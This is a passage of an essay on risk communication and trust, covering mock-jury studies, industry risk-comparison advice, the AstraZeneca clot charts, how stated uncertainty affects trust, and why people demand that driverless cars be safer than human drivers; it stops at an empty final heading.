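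Exxon had helped pay for the railroad study while facing about $5 billion in punitive damages for the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. Lempert worried that a company can distort the overall evidence by choosing which studies to fund, even if each is done well. He didn't dismiss the work over its funding, and he vouched for Hastie's integrity. Viscusi and Hastie's reply, *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damages Awards* (2002), called his account of their research "confusing and incorrect".

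The objection about discussion is weaker than it looked, because discussion probably wouldn't have made Viscusi's participants more lenient. In *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, Feigenson reviews a book on some twenty experiments with mock jurors and juries, and reports that awards became larger and more variable when people deliberated. Still, as MacCoun warns, experiments of this kind can show that a bias exists but not how large it is in actual trials. Jury awards can also be reduced later, as they were in the Ford and GM cases.

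Viscusi's mock jurors also failed to follow model instructions designed to produce economically efficient awards, and he concludes that they were "unwilling or unable" to do so. Clearer instructions might help jurors who were unable, but not those who were unwilling because they understood what the economist wanted and thought it was wrong.

### Trusting people who count lives

Many jurors may have started out with a low opinion of carmakers because companies are easy to distrust. But psychologists have found a similar reaction to ordinary people who are willing to sacrifice one life to save several. Participants in these experiments compare lives only with other lives, so the experiments test the other half of premise 4.

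Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of Trustworthiness from Intuitive Moral Judgments*, used dilemmas such as the one in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a large man off a footbridge into its path. Across five studies, participants thought that people who refused to push the man were more moral and trustworthy than people who would push him, and trusted those who refused with more money in economic games. Everett and colleagues suggest that people want partners who won't harm them just because doing so would save more lives. Someone could reasonably want this while agreeing that five deaths are worse than one.

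Robert had to choose which of two dying boys to save, and his choice caused little outrage when he thought about it carefully. People evidently don't distrust everyone who weighs one life against another. Both boys were already in danger, whereas the man on the footbridge was safe until somebody decided to use him.

Later work supports a distinction between being willing to harm some people to help more and giving strangers the same weight as one's family or compatriots. Counting lives impartially can mean either. In *The Costs of Being Consequentialist* (2018), Everett, Faber and colleagues found that participants strongly preferred people who refused to do the harm. Participants' preference for people who favoured those close to them was weaker, and appeared when they were choosing a friend or spouse but not a political leader.

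A much larger study during the COVID-19 pandemic, *Moral Dilemmas and Trust in Leaders During a Global Health Crisis* (2021), covered nearly 24,000 people in 22 countries. Participants trusted leaders less if they would sacrifice some people to save more, but trusted them more if they wanted to help everyone equally, for example by sending medicine wherever it would do the most good instead of keeping it for their own country. An official who argues from the number of lives saved could therefore gain or lose trust, depending on whether listeners think about the people helped or the people harmed.

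If driverless taxis replace human drivers, they will save some people and kill others who would otherwise have lived. Those deaths would be a side effect, whereas someone who pushes a man off a bridge to save others uses his death as the means. The distrust that Everett and colleagues measured may be weaker when deaths are a side effect.

Listeners also differ in whom they trust. In *Deontologists Are Not Always Trusted over Utilitarians* (2023), Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets varied several features of the dilemmas, including whether the harm was fatal and whether it came from acting or failing to act. Some of these affected trust, but the participants' own moral views mattered much more. Participants trusted people who shared their view on whether to sacrifice one person to save several. An engineer who presents a safety case to colleagues may conclude that the argument inspires trust,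 then fail to win the public's trust with the same argument.

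## What happens when one risk is compared with another

People explaining a very small risk often compare it with a familiar one. A one-in-a-million chance of dying may mean more to listeners who hear that the average American runs a greater risk from cars every week. Such a comparison only shows how large the risk is, but speakers often go further and suggest that anyone who accepts the larger risk should accept the smaller one too. This conclusion follows only if the figures capture what matters about both risks.

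### Advice for chemical plants

In 1988 Vincent Covello, Peter Sandman and Paul Slovic wrote a manual, published by the chemical industry's trade association, to help plant managers explain their emissions to the neighbours. The chapter *Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons* sorts comparisons into five ranks, from those the writers expected residents to accept most readily to those they expected to cause trouble. Most of the examples concern an unnamed air pollutant.

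| Rank | What the manager compares | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same risk at another time, with an official standard, or as estimated by someone else | The risk is 40% lower than before the plant installed scrubbers |
| 2 | Acting with not acting, one solution with another, or this town with other places | The risk of burning the waste is *x*, and the risk of burying it is *y* |
| 3 | An average day with the worst day, or one cause of a disease with all its causes | Emissions would raise the town's lung cancers from 500 to 500.15 a year |
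| 4 | Risk with cost or benefit, or one specific cause of a disease with another | The pollutant causes far less lung cancer than natural radon |
| 5 | Unrelated risks | The risk is lower than that of driving to this meeting |

Even a suspicious listener would find the comparisons in the higher ranks relevant. Those in the second rank mostly concern a real choice, although the manual warns managers not to leave out options safer than the one they favour. Lower-ranked comparisons are less relevant. An extra 0.15 cancers a year is one more case every six or seven years, and a resident may not see why the other 500 cases a year should make it acceptable. In the fourth rank, a manager who mentions the plant's jobs and taxes can seem to be offering a bribe or making a threat.

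Covello, Sandman and Slovic thought that comparing the risk from emissions with the risk from driving was almost guaranteed to cause outrage unless the audience already trusted the speaker. Residents would take it to mean that the emissions must be more acceptable than driving, and that people who drive have given up their right to object. Their manual calls this argument false. Driving is voluntary, familiar and under the driver's control, and residents are likely to think the emissions are none of these. Comparing the pollutant with peanut butter, which can contain traces of a natural carcinogen, may be even worse, because most people don't think of peanut butter as dangerous.

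The manual also advises managers to state the company's interest openly and, instead of asking for trust, to point residents to regulators, independent experts and even the assessments of the plant's opponents. This advice addresses doubts about premise 1, that the figures are right and honestly given. Choosing a different comparison cannot settle those doubts.

### Tests of the ranking

The manual's three authors based their ranking of risk comparisons on experience, and nobody had yet tested it. Roth, Morgan and colleagues (1990), in *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?*, asked four groups of people to judge 14 statements that the manual gives as examples. They found no correlation between these judgments and the manual's ranking. The comparison with unrelated risks, which the manual ranks last, did fairly well.

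Slovic and Covello, who had co-written the manual, responded to this result with Kraus in *What Should We Know about Making Risk Comparisons?* (1990). They accepted that critics might have been wrong to dismiss comparisons of unrelated risks. But they pointed out that the statement Roth and colleagues tested came with a disclaimer that its only purpose was "to gain some perspective on the size of the risk". The manual had expected residents to take offense at being told what they ought to accept, and this statement didn't tell them that. The setting was also calm, since respondents were advising a manager on how to talk to a concerned community. Slovic and colleagues expected unrelated comparisons to do worse with an angry or distrustful audience.

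Johnson (2003), in *Are Some Risk Comparisons More Effective Under Conflict?*, tested the ranking with over 200 New Jersey residents. One scenario repeated the original, and the other put the plant in the respondents' own area, during a conflict, with a manager the townspeople didn't know. The ranking failed in both. It did no better among people who lived near industry, often worried about pollution or said the scenario had made them angry. More than half of the ratings were positive. Respondents' own rankings differed so much that Johnson doubted whether any single order could be right.

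A conflict described on paper is milder than a real one. Each kind of comparison was also represented by a single example, so poor wording could have hurt the results for a good kind. Still, two studies more than a decade apart found no support for the ranking, and a manager has little reason to follow it closely. Neither study properly tested the narrower warning against implying that people should accept one risk because they accept another, since the crucial statement included the disclaimer.

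### The asbestos trial

Slovic, Kraus and Covello also ran an experiment in which a witness drew that conclusion. They recruited 117 people through a community newspaper to act as jurors in a mock trial. A company had supplied asbestos insulation to a junior high school, and the jurors had to decide whether the company had exposed students and staff to an unreasonable risk of disease. All of them learned that three years at the school raised a student's lifetime risk of death by 0.23 in a million. If 1,000 students attended for three years, the expected number of deaths would be 0.00023, or one death for about every 4,300 schools of that size.

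Thirty jurors got only this information. Another 27 also saw a table of lifetime risks.

| Activity | Deaths per million people |
|---|---|
| Smoking a pack of cigarettes a day for 20 years | 88,000 |
| Drinking one diet soft drink with saccharin a day for life | 170 |
| Chest X-rays | 41 |
| Eating four tablespoons of peanut butter a day | 11 |
| Living in a brick house (radiation) | 4 |
| Attending the school for three years | 0.23 |

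An expert witness for the company explained the table and concluded that nobody, including the witness's own family, needed to worry about attending the school. The remaining 60 jurors saw the same table and testimony, then heard an expert witness for the school criticise the comparisons.

| Information | Average perceived risk (1 to 7) | Guilty verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| The risk figure alone | 3.53 | 54% |
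| The figure and the comparisons | 2.48 | 30% |
| The figure, the comparisons and the criticism | 3.53 | 52% |

The comparisons had a large effect until someone challenged them, but the groups were small. About eight of the 27 jurors who saw the unchallenged table voted guilty, and six or seven more guilty votes would have closed the gap with the first group.

The first group later saw the table too and answered again. Of its 30 members, 21 lowered their rating of the risk and nobody raised it, but only two changed their verdict from guilty to not guilty. Some may have been reluctant to reverse a verdict they had just given. Others may have accepted that the risk was smaller than they had thought but still believed the company had done wrong.

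The school's expert first questioned the figure because it assumed an average level of asbestos in the air, and levels might be much higher at times, such as during repairs. The more fundamental objection was that accepting one risk doesn't commit anyone to accepting a smaller one. The expert argued that even a tiny risk is unacceptable if it brings no benefit or if a safer alternative would do the same job. The children also had no control over the asbestos in their school, whereas most of the other risks in the table were voluntary. The expert conceded that the risk might be "very low", but would not expose children "even to a theoretical risk" unnecessarily.

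Most of this testimony is an argument against premise 2, not against the figure. Yet it raised not only the number of guilty verdicts but also the jurors' ratings of the *risk* back to where they had been without the table. The remark about repairs alone may have had this effect. If it didn't, the jurors probably considered more than the chance of death when they rated the risk, as lay people did in the surveys of hazards. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because the jurors heard all the criticisms together.

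Neither expert discussed what would happen if the school removed the asbestos. According to Slovic and colleagues, technical analyses generally found that the asbestos posed far less risk to students than removing it would pose to workers. A comparison between leaving asbestos in place and removing it belongs in the manual's second rank. The school's expert would also have found it harder to dismiss than a comparison with diet soda, although the jurors had to judge the company's past conduct, not decide what to do next.

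Johnson (2002), in *Stability and Inoculation of Risk Comparisons' Effects Under Conflict*, repeated the trial with the same materials. The table again lowered perceived risk and guilty verdicts, and the criticism again raised them, but both effects were much weaker and changed only a minority of judgments. People's backgrounds mattered more, as did their general beliefs about risk, such as how likely they thought cancer was after any exposure to a carcinogen.

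In a new version of the trial, the company's expert raised and dismissed the likely criticisms in advance. Jurors who heard this seemed less likely to change their minds when the school's expert made the same points. Forewarning could help an honest speaker whose figures will face unfair attacks, but it could equally protect a misleading table from fair criticism.

### Losing trust and regaining it

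The jurors had never heard of the company or the experts, but a real company has a reputation before it publishes any figures. *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (Slovic, 1993) argued that disputes over risk result from distrust, not from public ignorance or irrationality. It also proposed an "asymmetry principle", by which trust is much easier to destroy than to create. The evidence came from college students, who said that bad events would lower their trust in the people running a nuclear plant much more than good events would raise it. *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004) found the same asymmetry among 396 people in Britain surveyed about genetically modified food.

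Some psychologists call this a negativity bias. However, an unbiased observer would often react in the same way, because an accident is rarer than a quiet month and therefore more informative. Suppose that a careful plant has an accident in 1% of months and a careless one in 5%. A month without an accident multiplies the odds that a plant is careful by

0.99 / 0.95 ≈ 1.04,

while an accident divides those odds by five. The plant would then need about 39 months without an accident to recover the trust it had lost. A resident who reacts much more strongly to one leak than to a year without any may be drawing the correct conclusion.

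Other evidence suggests that trust is less fragile than the asymmetry principle implies. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) describes two surveys in which people's reactions to news about nuclear power and the food supply depended both on whether the news was good or bad and on how much they already trusted the industry. People who trust a company may therefore lose little trust in it after an accident, and a good safety report may do little to win over those who distrust it. All these surveys measured reactions to particular pieces of news or imagined events, so they are weaker evidence about how trust in a real company changes over the years.

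Speakers can lose some credibility by giving a reassuring figure. Johnson and Slovic (1994), in *Explaining Uncertainty in Health Risk Assessment*, recruited 272 people through a university newspaper in Oregon and gave them invented news stories about a chemical or a radioactive gas. Readers thought the US Environmental Protection Agency was more honest when it put the risk at one in a thousand than at one in a million. A company with a product to sell would probably lose more credibility than a government agency by reporting a small risk.

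### The AstraZeneca vaccine

In March 2021, several European countries suspended AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine after reports of rare and dangerous blood clots. Some coverage compared the clots with other risks to put them in perspective. The Week's *The AstraZeneca blood clot risk in context*, for example, mentioned that about one in 4,656 flights of more than four hours leads to a deep vein thrombosis. That is around 20 times the clot risk that statisticians estimated for vaccinated people in their twenties. But the usual thrombosis after a flight is a different and less deadly condition, and people deciding whether to get the vaccine weren't choosing between it and a flight.

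Statisticians at the University of Cambridge's Winton Centre made a more relevant comparison in *Communicating the potential benefits and harms of the Astra-Zeneca COVID-19 vaccine* (2021). They compared the harm that the vaccine might do to an age group with the harm that it would prevent in the same group. They measured the benefit as the number of intensive care admissions the vaccine would prevent over 16 weeks, and thought these admissions roughly as serious as the clots. Because the benefit depends on how much virus is around, they drew separate charts for 2, 6 and 20 new infections a day per 10,000 people. The lowest rate was roughly Britain's in March 2021, and the highest was roughly its rate at the peak of the second wave.

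These figures are per 100,000 people and come from charts reproduced in The Guardian's *How the rate of ICU admissions prevented by having the AstraZeneca vaccine* (2021) and *Weighing up the potential benefits and harms of the Astra-Zeneca COVID-19 vaccine* (2021).

| Age | Serious clots caused | Admissions prevented, low exposure | Admissions prevented, medium exposure | Admissions prevented, high exposure |
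|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 6.9 |
| 30–39 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.0 | 24.9 |
| 40–49 | 0.5 | 5.7 | 16.7 | 51.5 |
| 50–59 | 0.4 | 10.5 | 31.0 | 95.6 |
| 60–69 | 0.2 | 14.1 | 41.3 | 127.7 |

For people in their sixties, the vaccine prevented about 70 admissions for every clot it caused, even when exposure was low. For people in their twenties, it caused slightly more clots than it prevented admissions when exposure was low, but prevented about six admissions for every clot when exposure was high. Saying only that the vaccine was safer than flying would have hidden these differences. The charts help explain why British advice treated people under 30 differently, while the European regulator held that the benefits outweighed the risks for adults of all ages.

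The result for people in their twenties depends on the choice of a 16-week period. The clot risk comes once, after the injection, while the protection continues. If exposure stayed low and protection lasted, the admissions prevented would outnumber the clots after about 22 weeks. The charts also leave out long COVID, hospital stays outside intensive care, and infections that a vaccinated person would have passed on. But another vaccine without the clot risk might be better than either option in the charts. The Winton Centre explained these limits and later warned readers that the charts were out of date because infections had fallen.

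*Infographics on risks associated with COVID-19* (Felgendreff, Siegers and colleagues, 2024) tested versions of the charts in Germany in April and May 2021. In the first experiment, 824 people saw no chart, the low-exposure chart or the high-exposure chart. Those who saw a chart rated the vaccine as less risky, at 3.63 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.18 for those who saw none. But they were no more willing to have it, with average ratings of 3.73 with a chart and 3.82 without. The high-exposure chart showed about nine times the benefit of the low-exposure one, but people who saw it were no more willing to be vaccinated.

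In a second experiment, with 986 people, the charts again made the vaccine seem less risky but did not change how likely people thought they were to get a clot from it. Felgendreff and colleagues suggest that people had included the vaccine's benefits in their overall judgment of its risk. Similarly, in the earlier experiments on nuclear power, reading about high benefits lowered ratings of risk. Confidence in the vaccine's safety predicted willingness to get vaccinated much better than whether someone had seen a chart.

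People may have taken the numbers into account even though willingness didn't change. Someone in their twenties who understood the low-exposure chart had a reason to become less willing. The charts compared AstraZeneca's vaccine with no vaccine, but many Germans preferred a different vaccine, and a person who turned down AstraZeneca's to wait for another may have accepted every figure.

The German experience fits both views of trust. Confidence in the vaccine's safety fell after the clot reports and had not recovered a month later, as the asymmetry principle predicts. In Britain, where the vaccine was developed, the same reports hardly changed how safe people thought it was, which suggests that existing trust can limit the effect of bad news. But the countries differed in many other ways, including how officials communicated the risk.

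### A comparison with driving that worked

The kind of comparison the manual recommends least did better in a larger experiment. In *Effects of side-effect risk framing strategies on COVID-19 vaccine intentions*, Sudharsanan, Favaretti and colleagues (2022) told 8,998 people in the United States and Britain about a hypothetical vaccine with a small risk of serious clots. Some also saw the death rate from motor vehicles or from COVID-19, and some saw the words "very low risk" beside the clot figure. About 65% of those shown no comparison said they would take the vaccine.

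| Addition | Change in share willing to take the vaccine |
|---|---|
| Death rate from COVID-19 | +0.8 points |
| Death rate from motor vehicles | +2.4 points |
| "Very low risk" | +3.0 points |
| Motor vehicles and "very low risk" | +6.1 points |

The effect of the COVID-19 comparison was too small to distinguish from zero, and that of the motor-vehicle comparison only just reached significance. The difference between the two could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that cars make a better comparison than the disease itself. It does suggest that mentioning road deaths doesn't always backfire. People who took this vaccine would get its protection as well as its risk, and they could refuse it, whereas a plant's neighbours usually can't refuse its emissions. The manual could therefore still be right about plant emissions.

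The label "very low risk" is awkward for anyone who wants to inform people without steering them. It gives the speaker's judgment of the risk without adding information about its size, yet it worked at least as well as a comparison. Sudharsanan and colleagues found that the additions also made the vaccine seem safer, though they couldn't rule out that the extra information made its source seem more reliable. They warn that the results may not apply to an existing vaccine that people already have opinions about. This difference may explain why their results were more encouraging than those from Germany.

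### Choosing a format

A speaker who decides against a comparison still has to choose how to present the numbers. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 101 studies of how people respond to differences between health risks. It found strong evidence that a treatment seems more effective when its effect is given in relative terms, such as "it halves the risk", than when the same effect is given in absolute terms. Relative differences also change people's intentions more.

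Pictures have a similar effect. A chart that shows only the people who are harmed makes a difference in risk look larger than one that also shows everyone who isn't. The Winton Centre's charts had circles for clots and admissions but none for the rest of each 100,000 people, so a reader might well overestimate the difference between 0.8 and 1.1. Full Fact's *What's going on with the AstraZeneca vaccine?* usefully added that both risks were extremely small.

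Wording also affects how much people worry about side effects. They worry less when they read that a drug harms 3 more people in 100, on top of the 10 who would have the problem anyway, than when they read the same information as 13 in 100 with the drug and 10 in 100 without it. According to Benda and colleagues, anecdotes and news of what other people chose also change intentions.

A format that makes an effect seem larger may make people less accurate, so these findings don't show which format is best. *Evidence-based risk communication*, an older review of 91 studies, found that absolute differences helped people understand risks more accurately than relative ones did, and seemed less likely to persuade them to accept a treatment. A company that uses only relative figures may therefore win more support by leaving people less well informed. It might also lose trust if they notice, but there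 is little evidence either way. Only four of the 205 findings that Benda and colleagues collected concerned trust, and the reviewers judged them insufficient to support any conclusion.

### Admitting uncertainty

Officials have long hoped that people would trust a risk estimate more if they knew how uncertain it was. In 1992, the Environmental Protection Agency told its staff that a thorough presentation, including important uncertainties, would increase public confidence in its science. Johnson and Slovic tested this assumption. In their first experiment, many readers didn't notice whether a story gave a range, and 58.5% of those whose story mentioned no uncertainty thought it had given a range. Later stories made the uncertainty clearer, some with a simple graphic. Johnson and Slovic tentatively concluded that people took the uncertainty as a sign that the agency was both honest and incompetent.

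More recent evidence suggests that admitting uncertainty does little harm if the speaker gives a range. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) surveyed 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic for *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. All of them read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught the disease needed hospital care. Some also read that the range was 10% to 34%, and others read only that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. These are the estimated averages, on scales from 1 to 7.

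| Statement of uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in those who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.28 | 4.67 |
| A range | 4.13 | 4.61 |
| A vague sentence | 4.02 | 4.55 |

All the differences are small, and the effect of the range on trust in the people who produced the number was not statistically significant. The upper end of the range was more than three times the lower, yet the range reduced trust in the number by only 0.15 points. In a second experiment, with 2,309 people in Britain, a range had no measurable effect on trust in the number or its source. The vague sentence again reduced trust in the number, but not in its source. Kerr and colleagues advise speakers to give a range wherever they can and to avoid general remarks about uncertainty.

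Admitting uncertainty did not increase trust in either experiment, although the Environmental Protection Agency had hoped it would. It may increase trust when researchers discuss the weaknesses of their own work. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes an experiment in which college students read news articles about cancer research. The students found the scientists who had done the research more trustworthy, and no less expert, when those scientists pointed out its limitations themselves.

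The figures in these experiments came from people with no obvious product to sell. Readers may be more suspicious of a company's range, especially if the company emphasises the favourable end. But if a company publishes only its best estimate and the true figure later proves much worse, people will have good reason to think the company misled them.

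## Why machines are held to a higher standard of safety

People who trust a company's crash figures may still refuse to ride in its driverless cars if those cars are only slightly safer than human drivers. Researchers have offered four explanations. People may feel betrayed when something that should protect them does harm, distrust algorithms in particular, blame a machine more than a person for the same crash, or think they drive much better than average. The first three relate to premise 5, that it doesn't matter who or what causes a death. The fourth relates to premise 2, because the average driver's crash rate leaves out what matters to someone who really does drive better.

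### Betrayal by a safety device

In 2003 Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff asked people to choose between two equally priced cars with different airbags (described in Aimone, Ball and King-Casas, *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task*, 2015). Drivers of the first car had a 2% chance of dying in a serious crash. Drivers of the second had a 1% chance, plus a 0.01% chance that the force of the airbag would kill them in a crash they would otherwise have survived. In 10,000 serious crashes, 200 drivers of the first car would be expected to die, compared with 101 drivers of the second.

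More than two-thirds of participants chose the first car, despite its higher risk. They hadn't misread the numbers, because people preferred the lower risk when they chose between 2% and 1.01% with no mention of a harmful airbag.

Similarly, *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports that participants preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of being ineffective to one with a 1% chance of being ineffective and a 0.01% chance of causing harm. The added risk of an ineffective vaccine was 100 times the risk of harm they avoided.

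Koehler and Gershoff used the term "betrayal aversion" for people's special dislike of harm caused by something meant to protect them. They found that people feel more betrayed by someone with a duty to protect them, so treason by a military officer seems a worse betrayal than treason by an orchestra conductor. People also awarded larger punitive damages, and awarded them more often, for a fire started by a smoke alarm than for one started by a refrigerator.

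Passengers mainly want a driverless taxi to take them somewhere. But if the company sells it as safer than a human driver, passengers are also buying protection, and a fatal crash may then feel like a betrayal. Shariff and colleagues suspect that safety promises have made reactions to early crashes worse for this reason. This is a guess based on experiments on airbags, alarms and vaccines.

The aversion also depends on how people make the choice. In *Safety First?*, Koehler and Gershoff (2011) report five studies in which people chose the safer product more often when, for example, they saw the risks in a picture, the product had positive associations, or they were choosing for somebody else. Koehler and Gershoff conclude that emotion drives much of the aversion. If so, an official who approves driverless taxis for other people may be less bothered by the risk of betrayal than a passenger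 about to get into one.

A larger experiment suggests that the aversion is common but far from universal. *Vaccine Hesitancy and Betrayal Aversion* (2022) gave hypothetical vaccine choices to 888 Americans in March 2021. More than a third were betrayal-averse, which lowered vaccine acceptance by 8% to 26%. The standard questionnaires on vaccine hesitancy did not detect this.

Economists use the term differently, to mean a dislike of being let down by a person. In a game that Aimone and colleagues ran with 56 students, a player could keep a safe $10 or trust a partner, who would then either share a larger sum or take most of it. In another version, chance, not the partner, determined the split. On average, students required at least a 49.4% probability of a good outcome to gamble on chance, but 53.5% to trust a person.

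If people thought of a driverless car as a lottery, this result would predict a *lower* standard for machines than for human drivers. "Betrayal aversion" therefore explains the higher standard only if people regard the car as a protector that has failed them, rather than as a lottery. The effect was also small. On average, the students demanded odds only about four points better from a person than from chance, and almost a third of them demanded better odds from chance.

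### Harm from acting and harm from waiting

The standard evidence for omission bias also comes from research on vaccination. *Vaccine Hesitancy* defines the bias as the tendency to regard harm from an action as worse than harm from inaction, even when inaction harms more people. In *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990), the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people whether they would vaccinate a child against a deadly disease when the vaccine could also kill. Many were reluctant even when the vaccine was much less likely to kill than the disease.

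Betrayal aversion would also predict reluctance to vaccinate, because a vaccine is supposed to protect. But it differs from omission bias, which is a preference for doing nothing. In Koehler and Gershoff's experiments, participants had to take one of two cars or one of two vaccines, so omission bias can't explain their choice. Omission bias may explain why someone won't push a man off a footbridge to save five others, but betrayal aversion doesn't apply there, because nobody had relied on the man for protection.

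For driverless taxis, the two biases would affect different people. A passenger choosing between a human-driven taxi and a driverless one acts either way, so only betrayal aversion is relevant. A regulator who refuses a permit leaves things as they are, so the people human drivers continue to kill are victims of an omission. If the regulator grants the permit, anyone killed by a driverless taxi is a victim of the regulator's action.

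### Losing faith in an algorithm

"Algorithm aversion" originally meant losing confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Psychologists also use the term for a general preference for a human over an algorithm that performs as well or better.

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey studied how people lose confidence in algorithms. Participants had to bet on either an algorithm's or a person's forecasts of outcomes such as how well students would do. Those who had seen the algorithm make forecasts were less willing to bet on it than those who hadn't, even if they had also seen it outperform the person. They seemed to forgive the person's errors more easily, even though the algorithm made fewer.

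The finding applies to self-driving cars. In a 2017 comment, *Psychological roadblocks to the adoption of self-driving vehicles*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan note that every major news organisation covered the first death involving Tesla's Autopilot, in May 2016. None of the other roughly 40,200 road deaths in the United States that year got as much attention. If people lose faith in a machine after watching it fail, and news organisations report every failure, people could lose confidence even in a fleet with a good record. They might also have a decent reason to react more strongly to a machine's mistake, since every car with the same software may share the fault, while one drunk driver is not evidence that other drivers are drunk.

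Later studies showed that the aversion is easy to weaken. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Shariff and colleagues cite a 2020 review by Burton, Stein and Jensen, which links aversion to a lack of control over the algorithm's decisions. This fits the national survey in which three in four Americans wanted to be able to take manual control of a driverless car, an option that taxis without passenger controls can't offer.

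In other settings people prefer algorithms. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people followed identical advice on numerical estimates and forecasts more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. This contradicts the idea that people dislike algorithms as such, but it is consistent with Dietvorst's result, because in most of the experiments people hadn't seen the algorithm fail.

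Public attitudes to AI also depend on the task it performs. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of these attitudes, of which only ten were about driverless vehicles. People tended to support AI that seemed to add to human abilities, as in medical diagnosis, and to be more sceptical of AI that seemed to replace human judgment or threaten rights. A driverless taxi replaces the driver completely, while automatic emergency braking only helps the driver.

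Worry about AI in general is a poor guide to what people think of its driving. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, sorted 5,255 Americans from a Pew Research Center survey into four groups by their views on AI's risks. The groups more worried about AI also saw more danger in behavior such as speeding and phone use on local roads. But how they compared AI with human drivers depended on their trust in AI, not on how worried they were.

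### Who gets the blame

A passenger might accept that a machine drives as well as a person and still think a death is worse if the machine caused it. Experiments on blame, which test this more directly than experiments on forecasting, have produced conflicting results.

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues gave participants descriptions of cars that killed a pedestrian while two drivers, each either a human or a machine, shared control. When only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made errors, participants blamed the machine less than the human. Awad and colleagues worried that juries would therefore be too lenient with carmakers whose automation is faulty.

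Liu and Du (2022) found in *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation* that when a human and an automated system shared the driving, people assigned more blame and responsibility for a crash caused by the automation than for an equivalent crash caused by the human. In earlier experiments, Liu, Du and Xu found that people also judged a crash to be more severe if a self-driving car was involved, even when someone else had caused it. The researchers attributed this to the affect heuristic (judging by feeling), because people already felt worse about self-driving cars.

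One possible reason for the disagreement is that Awad's most striking result applies only when a human and a machine are both at fault. People readily blame a human who fails to correct a machine's error, especially if the human's job was to watch the road. A driverless taxi has no such person, so the result is weak evidence of how people would react when one kills somebody. It is more relevant to cars that still need a driver's attention, where the public may blame the machine too little.

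Blaming a company for a death is different from demanding safer machines. Someone could hold a company fully responsible for a death, expect it to pay generously, and still want its self-driving cars on the road because they crash less than human drivers do. Researchers therefore have to ask people how much safer they want machines to be, or observe what they choose.

### How safe is safe enough?

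Shariff and colleagues ran two surveys with national samples from the polling company YouGov, then an experiment with workers recruited online. In each study, about half of the people said how safe a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in it, and the other half answered the same question about a human driver for a ride-sharing company. Everyone also rated their own driving.

| | First survey | Second survey | Experiment |
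|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 1,745 | 896 | 1,925 |
| Scale from 0 to 100 | Share of crashes avoided, compared with the average driver | Share of US drivers who are less safe | Share of US drivers who are less safe |
| Rating of own driving | Median 66 | Median 76 | Average 73, or 61 after a lesson on overconfidence |

In the first survey, only 11% of respondents said they would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. Among those asked about self-driving cars, people who thought they were more than 10% safer than average had about a tenth of the odds of accepting such a car that other people had. How people rated their own driving predicted acceptance better than age or sex did.

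People were also more willing to ride with a human than with an equally safe machine, at least at high levels of safety. In the first survey, the difference was clear only for drivers who avoided 75% or 90% of crashes. In the experiment, people on average wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human driver to be safer than 68%.

People also expect a lot of human drivers. Someone who wants a taxi driver to be safer than 68% of drivers would turn away about two-thirds of them. A self-driving car had to be safer than 79% of drivers, which is 29 points above the middle of the scale, but 18 of those points applied to human drivers as well. The extra demand on machines was 11 points, which is real but much less dramatic than the 11% figure suggests.

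At the bottom of the scale, the preference reversed. In the second survey, 19 people said they would ride in a self-driving car even if it was among the least safe drivers in the country, while only one said they would ride with a human driver that unsafe. Shariff and colleagues think the 19 may be enthusiasts who would accept a dubious safety record for the excitement.

The preference for a human driver also varied with how safe people thought their own driving was. In the second survey, people who didn't think they were safer than 75% of drivers had about three times the odds of accepting a human at that level of safety as of accepting a machine. Among those who did think so, the odds of accepting either were nearly equal. People who rate their own driving highly may have a low opinion of any other driver, human or machine.

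### Correcting people's opinion of their driving

If overconfidence makes people demand so much of machines, correcting it should make them demand less. The experiment tested this by telling half of the participants about the better-than-average effect, most people's tendency to rate themselves above average. The lesson gave three examples, including driving.

After the intervention, people rated their own driving 12 points lower and demanded less safety from human drivers. But the experiment detected no change in the safety they demanded from self-driving cars.

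This counts against the simplest explanation of the surveys, that people want an extremely safe machine because they think they are extremely safe themselves. The link could instead arise because some people choose high numbers on any slider, or because careful people may both drive well and insist on careful drivers. The question was also about taking a ride with a company, and a passenger's own driving skill is irrelevant if they would otherwise take a human-driven taxi.

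Participants had just read that people overrate their driving, so some may also have lowered their own ratings to match what they guessed the researchers expected, or to look modest. Those participants would have had no reason to think differently about a machine.

Overconfidence matters when people choose between a self-driving car and driving themselves. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (Rafe and Das, 2026) describes a national study by Agarwal and De Freitas in which people wanted less automation in their own cars than in other people's. This was because they rated their own driving more highly, not because they thought the technology would work worse for them.

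A driver who has 66% fewer crashes than average would be right to refuse a self-driving car that is 10% safer than average. If the average crash rate is 1, the driver's rate is 0.34 and the car's is 0.90, so switching would multiply the driver's risk by about 2.6. But drivers who believe they are this much safer than average are often wrong.

### Problems with the questions

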